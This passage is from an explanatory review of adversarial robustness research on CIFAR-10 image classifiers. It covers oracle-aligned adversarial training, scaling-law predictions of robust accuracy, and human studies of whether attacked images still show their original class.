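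2. Until the radius reaches 12/255, the method trains the network in the usual way. The target for a perturbed image is the network's own answer to the unaltered image, while a separate loss teaches it the correct label for the unaltered image.
3. Beyond 12/255, the method alternates between the two kinds of perturbation from one training step to the next.
4. For a label-changing perturbation, it runs an ordinary gradient attack at a radius of at least 16/255, then clips the result to the current radius. The target is a mixture of the network's answers to the unaltered image and to the more strongly perturbed one.
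5. For a label-keeping perturbation, the attack maximizes the loss minus λ times the LPIPS distance from the original, which penalizes changes that a viewer would probably notice. The target is the network's answer to the unaltered image.

The mixture in step 4 is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂),

where f gives the network's class probabilities and δ̂ is the stronger perturbation. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter of training, while λ rises from 0 to 1.

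Suppose the network gives an unaltered frog a probability of 0.90 for "frog" and 0.05 for "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed version 0.20 and 0.70. With α = 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76, and the target for "deer" is 0.18. The method reduces the conflict over labels but doesn't remove it, because the network still learns to call the picture a frog with 76% confidence, even if it now looks like a deer to everyone. "Deer" could get the higher target only if the network's probabilities for the two labels on the unaltered picture were less than 0.25 apart.

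### Results at 8/255 and 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues used two attacks, Square and RayS, for the main test at 16/255. Both search for perturbations without using gradients, and the researchers expected neither to change the label a person would give the image. The table compares their method with AWP, the strongest earlier method in their tests.

| Network and training | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
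|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18, Oracle-Aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Oracle-Aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

The new method improved robustness at both radii while losing almost no accuracy on unaltered images. It also improved the larger network's accuracy under attacks in norms it had not trained on, from 37.3% to 45.7% at an L1 radius of 5 and from 28.9% to 34.5% at an L2 radius of 1.

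But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of treating the two kinds of perturbation differently, because the growing radius could help by itself. Further ResNet-18 runs separate the two effects. In the first two rows below, the method treats both kinds the same, always using the network's output for the unaltered image as the target.

| Version | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square attack, 16/255 |
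|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius fixed at 16/255, no distinction | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Growing radius, no distinction | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Growing radius, two kinds of perturbation | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

The full method gains 8.6 points on unaltered images, 5.5 from the growing radius and 3.1 from the distinction. The distinction also adds about a point at 8/255, but it lowers the score by 2.2 points under the gradient attack at 16/255. That drop could be a good sign, since a network that follows human labels should change its answer when the picture changes class. The score also falls by 0.9 points under the Square attack, where the distinction should have helped because the attack is supposed to preserve the class. This drop is small but larger than the usual variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.14).

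### Does the stand-in match human judgement?

The method depends on several substitutes for human labels, but Addepalli and colleagues do not report testing these substitutes with people. They looked at examples and chose the smallest λ at which the perturbed images resembled the originals.

They also compared two versions of LPIPS. The version based on an adversarially trained network separated label-changing from label-keeping perturbations well, while the version based on an ordinary network could not. However, they had sorted the perturbations by source, counting those made against a robust network as label-changing and those made against an ordinary one as label-keeping. A robust network is trained to be insensitive to perturbations of the second kind, so it would register a smaller distance for them whatever people saw. Laidlaw and colleagues, who did test people, found that robust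 versions of LPIPS were worse at predicting whether a change was visible.

According to a theorem in the paper, there is always some λ for which the perturbation preserves the image's label. This is trivially true, because a large enough λ makes the attack leave the image practically unchanged. The theorem doesn't establish that the λ used in training is large enough.

For label-changing perturbations, the substitute is the network's prediction. If the network classifies a perturbed frog as a deer while people still see a frog, the target carries some of that error into the next round of training. The small weight of 0.2 limits this effect, but it also limits how much the network can learn from pictures that people now see as deer.

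Addepalli and colleagues got similar results when they replaced LPIPS with a second network, trained to tell whether a perturbation belonged to a given image or to another in the same batch. They reasoned that label-changing perturbations follow the contours of the picture, so the attack should avoid perturbations that match their image too closely. This version scored 80.6% on unaltered images and 50.8% under the gradient attack at 8/255, compared with 80.2% and 51.4% for LPIPS. Perhaps both measures track human labels, or perhaps any penalty that restrains the attack late in training would be enough.

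The right radius also depends on the image. Addepalli and colleagues noticed that the label a person would give changes at smaller radii for low-contrast images than for high-contrast ones. This is because an L∞ perturbation of radius ε can brighten the darker side of an edge and darken the lighter side, erasing any edge where the values differ by up to 2ε. At a radius of 16/255, it can remove a difference of 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. That might erase the whole outline of a grey bird against a grey sky, but a black horse on snow would keep its outline.

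Their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images. They take this as evidence that it mainly resists perturbations that don't change an image's class, since high-contrast images are the most likely to keep their class. This evidence is indirect, but it is the closest they come to checking this against what people see.

### Invalid images at 8/255

Addepalli and colleagues assumed that perturbations of 8/255 are safe on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found otherwise in 2024 while investigating why robust accuracy at this radius had stalled at about 71%.

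They began with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For artificial images as good as real ones, the estimate of E was 0.48. A straight line fitted to the networks' results converts loss into accuracy under attack:

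accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

The formula gives 89.8% at a loss of 0.48, so it predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and its training set become.

The formula was still useful at realistic sizes. It suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of training data. A better-balanced network, with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 high-end graphics processors running for about 3,000 years.

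The plateau of 90% is much less certain than the result for this network. A second formula that fitted the data about as well put E at 0.52, which converts to 86.8%. For images from one of the best generators the researchers had, both formulas give about 84%. On the same straight line used to convert loss to accuracy, 74% accuracy corresponds to a loss of 0.69, so the plateau is an extrapolation well beyond any network they trained. E also depends on the network's design and the training method, so it need not be a limit for every classifier.

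### What the raters saw

To find out what might cause such a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each perturbed image and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then did the same for the unperturbed versions.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the recorded class, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, such as a horse that had become a convincing dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

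| | All 10,000 test images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures are based on the unchecked assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. For every 1% of those images that people would mislabel, the 90.46% estimate falls by about 0.7 percentage points.

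The estimate also includes errors that the perturbation did not cause. It implies that the raters averaged 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 images, or 63.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this average was "25% lower" than on the unperturbed versions. The raters therefore missed about 300 of the unperturbed images if "25%" means percentage points (88.7% correct), or about 400 if it means a quarter lower (85% correct). These images were difficult before anyone altered them, which is probably part of why the network failed on them.

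Across the whole test set, people's estimated accuracy is 90.46%, an error of about 9.5%. Between 3 and 4 points of this error would have occurred without any perturbation, so the perturbation accounts for the other 5.6 to 6.6 points. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau of 90% is therefore partly luck. The 7.3% of images classed as invalid may also include some that people couldn't recognize even unperturbed, because the rule doesn't exclude them.

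The raters were members of the research team who knew the dataset well, which probably raised their scores, and they knew the images had been attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters are few, and they put some of the images online as a quiz so others could repeat the test. They point out that the attack targeted their network, not people, so the scores don't measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool people.

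Still, the central finding holds without a precise estimate. In about 280 cases, the network gave the same answer as most of the people, but the benchmark counted it as an error. Counting those answers as correct would raise the network's score from 73.7% to about 76.5%.

Invalid images do little to explain why the network falls short of people. The network scores 16.8 points lower than people on all the images and 17.0 points lower without the invalid ones, because removing those images raises both scores by about 6 points. On most of the images that fooled the network, at least some judges could still see the right class.

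### Can a benchmark leave the invalid images out?

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This is difficult partly because an attack makes a new set of images for every network. Gaziv and colleagues showed that robust networks produce more recognizable changes, so a weak network may fail on thousands of images that still show their class, while a strong one fails on fewer images but a larger share of them are invalid. A list of 727 images drawn up for one network would not suit another, and labelling a new set for each would take a lot of work.

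Finding an invalid perturbation also doesn't prove that the network is robust around that test image. AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the network, so it could miss another perturbation in the same ball that fools the network and leaves the picture recognizable. The network's accuracy against valid perturbations is therefore between 73.7%, if such a perturbation exists for all 727 images, and (7,371 + 727)/10,000, or 81.0%, if it exists for none of them. A better test would discard the invalid perturbation and keep searching.

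Attacks can also produce invalid images during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the ten-step attack used in training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. They trained their network on hundreds of millions of attacked images, and they suggest removing the invalid ones from training too.

### The current record

The network of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. MeanSparse, a variant that adds an operation to the same network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is the 75.3% that Bunzel's survey gives for the most robust network. Attacks adapted to the added operation lowered its score to 73.10%, putting it second. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the RobustBench record at the same radius was 42.66%.

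*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Because the network's outputs are partly random, the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random runs. The best earlier score the paper cites under that protocol is 71.29%. These figures are not directly comparable with the main ranking. Randomness can also hide weaknesses from a standard attack, as the multi-resolution classifier of Fort and Lakshminarayanan shows.

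RobustBench flags scores that may be too high because the attack was too weak, but not scores that may be too low because the perturbed images no longer show their original class.

### Tests that ask people

Some recent studies do check their images with people, though for attacks without a norm limit. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people on 3,000 real ImageNet photographs and 7,000 altered ones. Six attacks that change colours or use a diffusion model made the alterations, and people noticed the changes from all six.

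Their definition of a successful attack would exclude deceptive images. It requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original, and that the network's label differ from the one people give the altered image. A horse altered so that both the network and people call it a dog would fail both conditions. But the ratings measure whether an image looks modified, not whether it keeps its class.

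*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checked the labels directly. Its attack covers photographs with geometric patterns. Six people sorted 25 pictures at each level of difficulty into ten classes, with no time limit, and their accuracy averaged above 93% at every level. This check takes little work because the pattern doesn't depend on the network, so a small sample can represent the whole attack. Gradient attacks would require a new check for each network.

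### Heavy changes that leave the answer alone

Robust accuracy rewards a network for keeping its answer when an image is perturbed, even if the image has changed so much that it shouldn't. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies images changed so heavily that people can't recognize them, though the network still gives the original label with nearly full confidence.

The attack lowers the loss for the correct class, where the usual attack raises it, and sets a minimum perturbation size instead of a maximum. If a step brings the image closer to the original than the chosen L2 distance, a reversed projection pushes it back out.

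Five people labelled CIFAR-10 pictures made this way against an ordinary ResNet-18, and could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, they also saw pictures with random noise of the same L2 norm.

| Minimum L2 distance | Correct, attacked pictures | Correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
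| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The network classified every picture correctly, partly because Borji kept only the pictures on which it still gave the original answer. Almost every attempt to produce such a picture succeeded.

A distance of 16 is 32 times the customary L2 radius for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 74/255. The fall in human accuracy from 88% to below 10% is far too large to be chance, even though there are only 260 judgements in total. Only 12 of these are in the attacked column at distance 16, where 8% means one correct answer.

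People usually see no class in the heavily changed pictures, so most of these pictures are not invariance examples. The network had no "cannot tell" option, so it had to pick one of the ten classes, but it could have done so with low confidence.

It is less clear whether the attack hides the object any better than random noise would. Borji also used other networks as substitutes for human viewers, and one of them, VGG-11, recognized 80% of the attacked pictures at distance 5 but only 20% of the noisy ones. Borji takes this to mean that the attack preserves more recognizable structure than noise does. But people recognized 50% of the noisy pictures at that distance, so much of the difference probably comes from VGG-11's trouble with noise. People's recognition rates for attacked and noisy pictures differ too little to settle the question with so few answers. At distance 16, VGG-11 instead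 did better than people, recognizing 49% of the attacked pictures when people recognized 8%.

Adversarial training did not stop the attack. At the largest distance, an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy kept its original prediction on every picture, as the ordinary network did. This is unsurprising because adversarial training controls predictions only near the training images.

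But a network that keeps its answer is wrong only if people can no longer see the object, and the people in the pilot saw no pictures made with the robust network. Talbot and colleagues used a similar method, with more moderate changes, to make photographs of animals easier to recognize. So some of the pictures that count as successful attacks on the robust network might still show the right object.
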